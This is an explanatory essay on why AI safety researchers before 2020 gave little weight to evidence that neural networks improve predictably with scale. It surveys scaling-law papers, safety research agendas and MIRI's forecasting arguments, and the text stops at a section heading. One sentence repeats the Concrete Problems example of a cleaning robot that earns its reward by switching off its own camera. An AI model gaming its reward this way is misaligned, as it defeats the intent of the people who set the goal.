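# Why AI safety researchers discounted scaling evidence before GPT-3

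## Who were the AI safety researchers, and what is scaling?

AI safety researchers study how to build advanced artificial intelligence without causing serious harm, including human extinction. The field was small between about 2014 and 2020, when a few nonprofits, one institute at the University of Oxford, one large grantmaker and the safety teams of two AI companies did most of the work. In the same years, other researchers published evidence that neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI, improve predictably with more computing power, data and parameters. "Scaling" means improving a network this way while leaving the method largely unchanged.

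Most people in AI safety gave that evidence little weight, both in forecasting when human-level AI would arrive and in choosing what to work on. In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model about ten times larger than any before it, and the trend continued. There are several competing explanations for why a field devoted to thinking ahead about AI had given the trend so little weight.

### Networks, loss and learning curves

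A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or a stretch of text in numerical form. These pass through layers of simple arithmetic, in which the parameters act mostly as multipliers, and come out as an answer, such as a probability for each word that might come next. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. A program feeds the network some examples, measures how wrong its answers are, calculates how to nudge each parameter to reduce the error slightly, makes those changes, and repeats.

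A language model predicts text one piece at a time, and the loss measures its error. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece that came next, its loss on that piece is −log *p*. Training lowers the average loss. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Researchers often count it in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

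A learning curve plots a model's error against the amount of data or compute that went into training it. A formula fitted to such results is a scaling law, and it is usually a power law. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives the one for the GPT-3 family of models as

loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048),

where *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), which is about 0.90, so ten times the compute buys a loss roughly a tenth lower. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and anyone with a ruler can extend it. The ruler is no guarantee that the next, larger network will land on the line.

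It is also hard to tell how much a drop in loss matters. Branwen gives rough figures for English text, in bits per character. A program that guesses at random among the 256 possible values of a byte has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers the loss to about 5, learning spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, a model's sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, a few sentences at a time can pass for human writing. People who play the same guessing game reach about 0.7.

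The more interesting skills on this ladder reduce loss by smaller amounts. A model that always picks correctly between "he" and "she" beats one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. The figures are illustrations rather than careful measurements, but they support the main argument for taking loss seriously, which is that a model would need some equivalent of a person's knowledge and reasoning to predict text as well as the person can. Branwen admits to never having found this argument convincing before GPT-3. There might not be enough text, or networks might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns forever, or stall at a poor level until somebody invented a different design.

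### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that scaling up known learning methods is enough, or nearly enough, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. This is a much stronger claim than any scaling law. A scaling law describes only loss, so a person can accept it as an accurate fit and still think it has little to do with general intelligence.

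Branwen distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong form holds that researchers need only a network design that they can apply fairly uniformly and keep enlarging. Self-attention, the central mechanism in the GPT models, is one candidate. As researchers trained ever larger networks on ever more varied data, more sophisticated behavior would emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The weak form holds that AGI requires the right algorithms for distinct faculties, much as a mammal's brain has distinct parts, and that people must still invent and tune these algorithms one by one, though plentiful compute helps them search. Each part may be very large and may itself improve with scale.

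Believers in the strong form see a language model's steadily falling loss as progress toward AGI, while believers in the weak form think it may be one component getting better, with an unknown number of components still to be invented. Branwen ascribes the strong form to OpenAI, particularly Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, and the weak form to DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owns. Branwen wrote this after GPT-3, as an outsider interpreting how the two companies behaved, and neither company had described itself in those words.

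### GPT-3 as the dividing line

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI trained it in the same basic way, to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection taken mostly from the internet. Training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, which is only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Branwen puts the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million.

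GPT-3 surprised people with its ability to pick up a task from the prompt, the text that the model continues. Given a few examples of a task, it could often perform that task on a new case. It could translate, do some arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and complete analogies from American college entrance tests, all without further training or changes to its parameters. GPT-2 had shown much less of this ability.

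GPT-3 serves as a dividing line because it tested whether earlier scaling trends would continue in a much larger model. Many people, including Branwen, who knew the scaling studies, had expected the returns to size to shrink before networks grew so large. The large language models of the previous year or so had suggested to Branwen that the curves were starting to bend, and that growth beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. Instead, the loss fell about as far as the earlier studies had forecast. But those studies' loss curves had not shown that GPT-3 would learn from examples in its prompt, and Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that this ability would appear at that scale.

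So a researcher writing in 2018 or 2019 had evidence about loss and about scores on particular tests, and had to guess at the rest. Writing from before May 2020 is the fairest guide to how researchers guessed. Opinion did not change immediately when GPT-3 was announced that month. The announcement attracted little notice at first, and Branwen doubted that many organizations would change their approach to research because of it.

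### The safety field from 2014 to 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked mainly on the mathematics of ideal reasoning. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied long-run risks to humanity, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a standard reference for the field. AI Impacts, a small project led by Katja Grace, collected evidence on when and how advanced AI might arrive. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, paid for much of the field's work and had staff who studied AI forecasting. OpenAI and DeepMind were building AI systems, and each employed a safety team.

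Five research agendas give a fair picture of what the technical part of this field thought worth doing. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the first of them that December, along with six supporting papers. The main document is now best known by the title it received in 2016, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask questions such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove, and how an agent could have justified trust in a successor more intelligent than itself. This kind of mathematical research on ideal reasoning and decision-making is now called "agent foundations", and it is meant to make a well-understood and safe AI design possible.

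MIRI adopted the new title partly to distinguish the work from a second agenda, which stayed closer to existing technology. That agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), lists eight problems, including how to make a system recognize when its training examples leave its instructions ambiguous and how to make it stop once it has achieved a goal well enough.

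In the same year, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). It describes five kinds of accident, using the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or earn its reward for a tidy room by switching off its own camera. The researchers wanted problems that people could start experimenting on immediately, and they argued that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence.

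DeepMind's agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), followed two years later. It proposes training a separate model to learn what a user wants from their feedback on an AI system's behavior, then training the system to score well according to that model. For tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided, systems already trained this way would help with the judging. The latest of the five, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), is dated 11 June 2020, about two weeks after GPT-3. It examines how 29 research directions might bear on human extinction and what harm each might do.

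The people behind these five documents overlapped and exchanged ideas, so the documents are not five independent opinions. Andrew Critch helped write both MIRI's second agenda and ARCHES, and David Krueger worked on both DeepMind's agenda and ARCHES. Paul Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and Taylor and colleagues thank him for seeding many of their initial ideas. Leike and colleagues acknowledge discussions with people at OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. If the agendas share a blind spot, these connections among a few dozen people may be enough to explain it.

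### What the agendas contain on scaling

None of the five makes its case with a compute trend or a learning curve. The table gives the nearest thing that each contains.

| Agenda | Compute trends or learning curves | Nearest remark |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | None | Smarter-than-human systems may arrive "in ten years or in one hundred years" |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | None | Recent successes in image captioning, Atari games and Go show rapid progress |
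| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | None among the trends said to make safety work more pressing | Those trends are reinforcement learning (training by reward), more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | None | Spreading reinforcement learning over many machines has brought "major improvements" |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | None in the argument for acting now | The timeline is "unknown"; a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers supplies the forecast |

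Leike and colleagues come closest, crediting larger computing setups with real gains and remarking that deep networks have a history of scaling well to very complex inputs. But they offer no figures or extrapolation, and "scalable" in their title refers to the safety method, which they want to keep working as AI systems surpass human performance. Taylor and colleagues also assume that AI systems will grow more powerful. They write that many present systems avoid pursuing their goals to extremes simply because they lack resources and capabilities, and that this protection will weaken as the systems improve, but they do not estimate how quickly.

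Critch and Krueger rely on a survey of expert opinion by Katja Grace and colleagues. On average, the experts forecast a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 10% chance that they would within nine years. If the experts had overlooked the learning curves, anyone who relied on the survey would have repeated the oversight.

The blanks in the table are weaker evidence than they look. A research agenda lists problems and reasons for working on them, and it may omit a forecast because its argument does not depend on one. The Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy did much of their thinking about AI timing elsewhere, in reports, blog posts and conversation. Amodei is the best example of why omissions can mislead. *Concrete Problems*, on which he was lead author, leaves compute out of its list of trends, but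 he is one of the two people Branwen singles out as believers in scaling.

### Three meanings of "discounting"

A safety researcher who gave little weight to scaling before GPT-3 may have been in any of three quite different positions.

Some AI safety researchers may not have seen the evidence. The scaling studies appeared in machine learning papers and on company blogs, which someone trained in logic or moral philosophy had no professional reason to read. Someone could also follow the famous results, such as the 2016 victory at Go, without ever seeing a learning curve. The best sign that researchers hadn't seen the evidence is a forecast or debate about AI timing in which the curves were clearly relevant but nobody mentioned them.

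Others saw the evidence and judged it weak. Branwen, for example, though outside the safety groups, knew the scaling papers before GPT-3 and still predicted that the curves would soon bend. People who held this view usually recorded their reasons. They might doubt that the trend would continue, that anyone would pay to continue it, or that lower loss would ever amount to general intelligence. We can check such reasons against what was known at the time, though someone could have had good reasons and still been wrong.

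Researchers could also accept the scaling evidence and continue the same work without being inconsistent. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they expected almost any sufficiently advanced AI system to raise, and they granted that systems built from "poorly understood heuristics" might reach superintelligence. Someone who later became convinced of scaling could have kept to their agenda for those reasons, or dropped it for fear that there was no longer time to finish the mathematics. Leike and colleagues designed their method so that a more capable agent could be substituted when one became available, so faster progress would have changed the urgency of their work more than its content. A researcher who responded this way would have changed their forecast but kept the same projects.

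The same person could hold all three positions in turn between 2014 and 2020, so the date of a remark matters as much as its author. There was much more evidence by early 2020 than in 2014, so calling it thin was a different judgment by then.

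## What evidence for scaling existed before GPT-3, and how easy was it to see?

Most of the published evidence for scaling before GPT-3 comes from five studies. One was published in 2001 and the other four between December 2017 and January 2020, so a researcher who formed a view of AI timelines in 2015 had very little of it to read. The studies differed in what they varied and what they measured, and only the last focused on the kind of language model that became GPT-3.

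### More data: 2001 to 2017

Around 2000, Microsoft researchers Banko and Brill wanted a better grammar checker. They could refine the learning algorithm, design better inputs for it, or train an existing algorithm on far more text. They tried more text first because it was cheap, and *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001) describes the result. The task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so the training examples were free.

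"Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation" (2001) tested how well four simple learning programs, none of them a deep neural network, could choose between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". The programs learned from larger and larger amounts of text, up to a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. Average accuracy over ten sets of words rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in text, and was still rising at a billion words. Going from a million words to a billion raised accuracy from 96.2% to 98.8% for "then" and "than", removing about two-thirds of the errors, and from 81.8% to 90.2% for "among" and "between", removing a little under half.

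The slogan "more data beats better algorithms" is a stronger claim than Banko and Brill made. They suggested that the field reconsider how it divided time and money between algorithms and data, "at least" for this task, and they noted that very few tasks come with a billion words of free labeled data. When their programs labeled extra text themselves, accuracy improved at first and then fell.

Sixteen years later, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu ran a much larger experiment of the same kind with deep networks. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) covered translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field, the team shuffled a standard dataset and cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size, with the largest a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest. For each portion, they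 searched for the network size that performed best. The work took about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips.

In all four fields the error followed a power law,

error = *a* × *m*^(−*b*),

where *m* is the amount of training data, *a* is a constant and the exponent *b* sets how quickly the error falls. The exponents in the table are theirs. The last two columns follow by arithmetic, on the assumption that the trend continues.

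| Field | What counts as error | Exponent *b* | Fall in error from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong labels | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times as much |
| Translation | Wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times as much |
| Language modeling, by character | Loss | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times as much |
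| Language modeling, by word | Loss | 0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times as much |

Earlier theoretical work had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but real networks learned more slowly than predicted, and nobody could explain why. Language modeling, GPT-3's field, had the smallest exponents. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need much more data to become much more accurate. A careful reader in 2017 could reasonably have expected from these results that language would be the last field to benefit from scaling.

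Their findings on network design are more relevant to the scaling hypothesis. A better design lowered the whole error curve but did not make it steeper. Two quite different types of word-level network had almost the same exponent, and changing the training procedure for the character-level network lowered its error by about 5% but barely changed the slope. If that pattern is general, new ideas give a one-time gain, and data and computing power determine the rate of progress after that.

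The largest networks tended to do a little worse than the trend predicted, and some would not fit in the memory of the available chips. The longest training runs took six weeks. When the team tuned the word-level models more carefully, they came back to the trend line or just above it, which suggested that poor tuning had caused the shortfall. But anyone who saw a large model fall short of the trend would have had to decide whether the trend was ending or the model needed more engineering work.

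Baidu's study also had predecessors within deep learning. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 speech recognition paper led by Dario Amodei, then at Baidu, in which errors fell as a power law in the amount of training data. They also cite Chen Sun and colleagues at Google, who found in 2017 that image classifiers improved with more data but described the improvement as logarithmic rather than as a power law.

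### Larger batches and larger models: 2018 and 2019

More chips speed up training only if they can work at the same time. Each training step averages the adjustments computed from a batch of examples, and engineers usually divide the batch among many chips. The largest useful batch therefore limits how many chips can help.

At OpenAI, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, looked for a way to predict that limit. They used a statistic called the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is

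noise scale = (total variance of the adjustments across examples) ÷ (squared length of the average adjustment).

A few examples are enough if they all call for nearly the same adjustment, but if the adjustments differ widely, averaging over more examples gives a better step. In the team's model, a step with batch size *B* makes 1 / (1 + noise scale/*B*) of the progress that a perfect step would make. A batch equal to the noise scale makes half of that progress, and a batch ten times larger makes 91% of it but takes ten times the computation.

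They tested this on eight tasks, from recognizing handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2, by training at many batch sizes and retuning the learning rate each time. The largest useful batch ranged from 20 examples, for a small network that compresses images, to more than 10 million for Dota 2. The noise scale predicted these sizes to within roughly a factor of ten. For the full five-player version of Dota 2, they lacked the resources to run the complete comparison and gave only a lower bound.

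The noise scale also rose during training as the loss fell, and it tended to be larger for harder tasks. This favored scaling because the hardest problems could use the most hardware at once. McCandlish and colleagues present the work as a guide to using the fast-growing supply of training compute that OpenAI had documented earlier that year in "AI and Compute". But they don't discuss how capable a network becomes when trained on more hardware, and a reader would need several more steps to get from batch sizes to an arrival date for AGI.

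In September 2019, a team based mainly at MIT published a formula that covered model size and data together. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, used six image datasets and three text datasets. They cut each dataset in half repeatedly, down to a thirty-second or a sixty-fourth of its full size, and varied the number of parameters by a factor of at least 4,096. This gave them 42 to 49 combinations of model and data for each dataset. The core of their formula is

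error = *a* × *n*^(−α) + *b* × *m*^(−β) + *c*,

where *n* is the amount of data, *m* is the number of parameters, and *c* is the error that remains however large both become. A further adjustment handles models so small, or so short of data, that they do no better than guessing.

When researchers enlarge a model but keep the dataset the same, the formula's second term shrinks toward zero and the error levels off at a level set by the other two terms. Machine learning researchers usually compared models on fixed datasets, so they would often have seen diminishing gains from larger models even where more data would have restored the trend.

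Rosenfeld and colleagues also fitted the formula only to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, then used it to predict the error for all the larger combinations of model and dataset size. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs, the predictions differed from the measured errors by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. On a collection of 100 million words from Wikipedia, the average difference was 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7%.

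This was the first good evidence in the series that such a curve could be extended accurately in both directions. But the networks were small. The largest text model had 41 million parameters, while GPT-2, which was already public, had 1.5 billion. Accurate predictions across a factor of sixteen at that size did not show what would happen at a thousand times the size.

### The language model scaling laws of January 2020

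Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, closed much of that gap. Working at OpenAI, they trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that only encode vocabulary and word position. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also varied the networks' shape, the batch size and the length of the passages. Their main measure was loss on text the model had not seen.

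They found a separate power law for each of the three ingredients, which holds when the other two are plentiful:

- loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters
- loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / *D*)^0.095, where *D* is the number of tokens
- loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050, where *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days, used as efficiently as possible

Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6%, and doubling the compute by a little over 3%. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. With the number of parameters fixed, the network's shape hardly mattered, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. This is the best support from before GPT-3 for the idea that researchers could keep enlarging a single design.

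Kaplan and colleagues also used the laws to work out how best to use a larger compute budget. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only about 1.9 times as much data, and they recommended stopping training long before the model had learned all it could. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. OpenAI followed this advice four months later. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain that they used the analysis to train much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

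The advice turned out to be wrong about the balance between model size and data. In December 2021, DeepMind reported in *Scaling Language Models* that its largest model, Gopher, departed noticeably from the line through its smaller models on several collections of text. Either Gopher had too little training or the trend changed at that size. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that too little training was the problem. They concluded that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion as compute increases, and demonstrated this with Chinchilla, which was smaller than Gopher but outperformed it after training on much more text. Their formula, described in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), has the same three parts as the core of the MIT formula: a floor, a term for model size and a term for data.

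The correction slightly supports both sides of the argument. People who distrusted the exact constants in early 2020 were right to do so, but the corrected recipe gets a lower loss from the same compute, so the mistake had made scaling look less productive than it was.

The best evidence for scaling included a warning that the scaling laws might fail at around the size of the next big model. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory that explained the laws, and wrote that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. They knew the curves had to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They had also found that their own equations contradicted each other at large enough scales. If data grows as slowly as they recommended, the loss predicted by the compute law eventually falls below what the data law allows for that much text. They estimated that this would happen at about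 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and considered that point still many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3's training run came within a factor of three of that compute figure.

### Why the curve looked unimpressive

These gains look modest in the formula for the GPT-3 family, loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048), where *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so *C*^(−0.048) is about 0.675 and the loss is about 1.73.

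This loss uses natural logarithms, so a loss of 1.73 means that GPT-3 gives the token that actually comes next a probability of e^(−1.73), or roughly 18%. This figure is a geometric average, and the probability is much higher for some tokens and much lower for others. The same calculation for other amounts of compute gives the following.

| Training compute, in petaflop/s-days | Loss from the formula | Typical probability given to the correct token |
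|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 2.06 | 12.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | 15.8% |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | 17.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.65 | 19.2% |

At this rate, halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute. To someone thinking about research budgets, this looks like a clear case of diminishing returns, a phrase Kaplan and colleagues used themselves.

A model can also have very uneven abilities that a single loss figure doesn't show. In tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-3 correctly answered 71% of the questions in a trivia benchmark after seeing some examples, but it recovered fewer than 1% of words that were spelled backwards.

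The effect of examples in the prompt was even harder to foresee. On LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, adding examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by about 10%. Yet the loss fell smoothly as the models grew, and Brown and colleagues found little or no departure from the compute trend when they extended it by another two orders of magnitude.

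Kaplan and colleagues had raised this possibility in January. They compared loss to the total output of an economy, whose smooth growth doesn't reveal the inventions behind it, and wrote that smooth improvements in loss might likewise hide qualitative changes in ability. They left to later research the question of whether lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks.

### Was the evidence too scattered to notice?

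One plausible explanation for the neglect is that the evidence was scattered and nobody had put it together. Banko and Brill presented their work at a computational linguistics conference. The later studies came from a Chinese company, OpenAI and a university group, and addressed engineers planning datasets, dividing up batches or choosing network sizes. One study measured accuracy against words of text, another measured wrong characters against hours of speech, and another measured batch sizes. Before January 2020, none of them gave a formula for error in terms of total training compute, the quantity a forecaster could most easily have combined with hardware prices and budgets.

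The specialists were not fully aware of each other's work either. Kaplan and colleagues say they had finished their own study before the paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues appeared. Their results also conflicted with Baidu's on how the amount of data should grow with model size. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured an exponent for word-level models that implies about 28 times as much data for a network ten times larger. For the same increase in parameters, the rule in the OpenAI paper requires only about 5.5 times as much data to avoid overfitting, which is when a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of general patterns. An outsider who found both papers would have had to work out which to believe. The closest thing to a synthesis was a few paragraphs on related work in the OpenAI paper.

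But the scattered papers were much easier to find by searching than by chance. Hestness and colleagues discuss Banko and Brill in their Baidu study. Rosenfeld and colleagues discuss both papers and describe the Baidu study as the most relevant to their own. Kaplan and colleagues cite all three. Anyone who found one of the later papers could reach the earlier ones through its references in an afternoon, and the Baidu paper's title states its main finding plainly. That the papers were scattered is a reasonable excuse for a philosopher or logician who followed AI from a distance, but a weaker one for people whose work was to forecast AI progress and who had reason to look.

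Some of the best-known people in the field had access to the evidence. Amodei, lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, helped write both OpenAI papers. The scaling laws paper thanks Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, two of his co-authors on *Concrete Problems*, and Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, for discussions and comments on drafts. These acknowledgments show only that the three had access to the results, not what they thought of them. Still, by January 2020 the strongest evidence had reached people at OpenAI and at the field's largest funder.

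The dates of these papers matter more than their venues, because the scaling laws paper came out only about four months before GPT-3. That gave the field very little time to absorb the result, argue about it and change its research plans. The paper did not exist in 2018, and for most of the period before GPT-3, the case for scaling in language rested mainly on Baidu's study, in which language had the least encouraging exponents. Critics who fault safety researchers for ignoring "the scaling laws" before GPT-3 often fail to distinguish the years before the paper from the few months after it.

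Gwern Branwen knew the papers and still expected the curves to bend, which is the best evidence that collecting them would not have been enough. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen traces this impression to models from Salesforce, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft whose results seemed poor for their size: CTRL, Meena, Megatron-LM, T5, Turing-NLG and GPipe.

These models were a bad guide to the trend because their makers had trained them in different ways on different data, and their publicized parameter counts were a poor measure of how much training each had received. Brown and colleagues report that the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took about the same compute to train as Facebook's RoBERTa-Large, though it was more than seven times larger. Points like these do not lie on a single curve, and a person who draws a line through them may see a bend caused by differences in training.

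Other well-informed people made the same inference. In April 2020, Yonatan Bisk and other language researchers noted that Turing-NLG was about twice as large as Megatron-LM but did only 1.5% better on LAMBADA, and argued that continuing to add hardware and data was "not the path forward". A month later, GPT-3 beat the previous best LAMBADA score by 8 percentage points without any examples in its prompt, and by 18 with them.

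Bisk's group and Branwen were both looking at results from the largest models available, and these results appeared to contradict the smooth curves in the scaling papers. A safety researcher who had read all of those papers would also have had to decide whether to trust the fitted curves or the results from the latest models.

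## Did safety researchers expect AGI to need new ideas about intelligence?

Some of the most influential did, and this gave them a reason to discount scaling evidence even when they knew about it. If today's methods are missing something essential, a curve showing how they improve with more computing power reveals little about when AGI will arrive. The argument has three premises:

1. Computing power without the right algorithm does not produce general intelligence.
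2. Nobody yet knows the right algorithm.
3. Finding it will take new ideas, and nobody can predict when people will have them.

If all three claims are true, trends in computing power are a poor way to predict when AGI will arrive. Few people dispute the first. The second conflicts with the scaling hypothesis, which is that known learning methods are enough or nearly enough. The third is more plausible for deep insights than for ordinary engineering improvements, which a large research field produces fairly steadily.

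### Why a hardware trend might not give a date

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) sets out a more careful version of the argument. Yudkowsky published the essay in December 2021, after GPT-3, and much of it consists of imaginary conversations, including one set in 1988, when he was eight. It is therefore better evidence of how the argument works than of what he believed in earlier years.

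In this version, ideas and computing power can partly replace each other. The better people understand intelligence, the less computing power they need to build it. In symbols, AGI becomes possible at the first time *t* when

*H*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)),

where *H*(*t*) is the available computing power, *K*(*t*) is what people know about building AI, and *R*(*K*) is the computing power that AGI requires at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot *H*. They have no good measure of *K* and know almost nothing about *R*. Knowledge grows, so the requirement falls, and at some point the two sides should meet. But a forecaster who can draw only one of the curves cannot tell when.

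This does not imply that AGI is far away. Yudkowsky was criticizing a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which estimated the computing power needed for AGI partly by comparison with the human brain. According to *Biological Anchors*, a later essay on the dispute, Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected the method but expected AI sooner. He thought such estimates would usually be too high, because they assumed AGI would need as much computing power as the best method known at the time, and people would find methods that needed less.

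Yudkowsky also objected to any use of the brain's computation to predict when AGI would arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they also use computation too differently for the comparison to be useful.

That objection is much weaker against learning curves, which involve no biology. A scaling law measures how one known method improves with more computing power, so it gives a forecaster part of the information about *R* that Yudkowsky considered missing. It doesn't show how low the loss must go before a system counts as an AGI.

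### What Yudkowsky and MIRI wrote in 2008 and 2013

Yudkowsky made parts of the same argument in earlier writing, including a blog post of 17 November 2008 called "Logical or Connectionist AI?". "Connectionist" is an older word for neural networks, which many people saw as the main rival to programs that reason by explicit rules of logic. According to a summary that MinibearRex (2012) reprinted on the forum LessWrong, the post's main point is that these are just two of many possible designs.

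Yudkowsky stated the first premise when he wrote that the logic-based programs would not become generally intelligent even on a computer the size of the moon. He was more guarded about neural networks. He noted that they had failed to produce real AI for 30 years, but he did not think this alone supported any conclusion. He objected to people treating the failure of logic-based programs as evidence for neural networks.

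Yudkowsky also argued in the post that work on safe AI was urgent because it is hard to predict how long new ideas will take. The perceptron, an early neural network, appeared in 1957. By his count, it took another 17 years for anyone to invent backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each parameter in a network with several layers. The idea looks so simple in hindsight that he would have guessed it took a few hours, or three days at most. He concluded that the mathematics of safe AI might also take decades, so people should start on it even if AGI was 30 years away.

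Some readers cite the post as proof that he expected little from neural networks. Others think he rejected only a bad analogy, which assumes that a program will be intelligent because it shares one of the brain's features. The post's tone fits the first reading, since he mocks networks as a 30-year-old idea that people were still selling as a revolution. But its logic fits the second, and he gave no argument that larger networks would fail.

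In late 2008 Yudkowsky also debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might overtake people, in an exchange collected in a book by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala. They debated, among other things, how far a single AI design could generalize and scale before researchers had to tailor it to each field of knowledge. Yudkowsky argued that it could go a long way. In his 2021 essay he wished he had stressed more that he was arguing for a minimum, because his reactions to AlphaGo, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested that he had partly forgotten this himself.

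"AGI needs new ideas" could mean that it needs a few deep insights, or a huge number of small improvements, field by field. Yudkowsky was closer to the first view and had argued against the second, but the success of general methods still surprised him.

MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) applied the argument to forecasting. It argued that hardware trends were not enough to predict when AI would arrive, because people might have sufficient hardware and still lack the software. AI probably required "fundamental mathematical insights", whose timing is hard to predict. As an example, the essay cited the mathematician David Hilbert, who reportedly told an audience in the early 1920s that all of them would probably live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that a certain number is transcendental. Mathematicians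 proved the third within a few years and Fermat's last theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis was still unproved in 2013.

The essay also gave figures on how much software improvements can reduce the need for hardware. One production planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution roughly 1,000-fold and better algorithms roughly 43,000-fold. In chess, the program Deep Junior played at world-champion level in 2003 with a hundredth of the computing power that IBM's Deep Blue had used six years earlier. Extrapolating from hardware alone would have missed most of the improvement in both cases.

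But chess was also the best counterexample to the claim that progress is unpredictable. In 1989 David Levy asked 43 participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human champion. One gave the correct year, 1997, while 28 guessed later years and one said never. Forecasters who extended the trend in playing strength came very close. MIRI therefore thought it might be worth looking for a measure on which progress is steady enough to extrapolate and a given score reliably means that AGI has arrived, though it knew of none.

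Scaling laws later provided the first property but not the second, so a reader who still accepted MIRI's 2013 standard would have found them relevant but insufficient.

MIRI deliberately kept its forecast wide. It thought nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. Someone could accept both limits and still think that AI would more likely than not arrive by 2043.

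### Moravec's forecast from computing power

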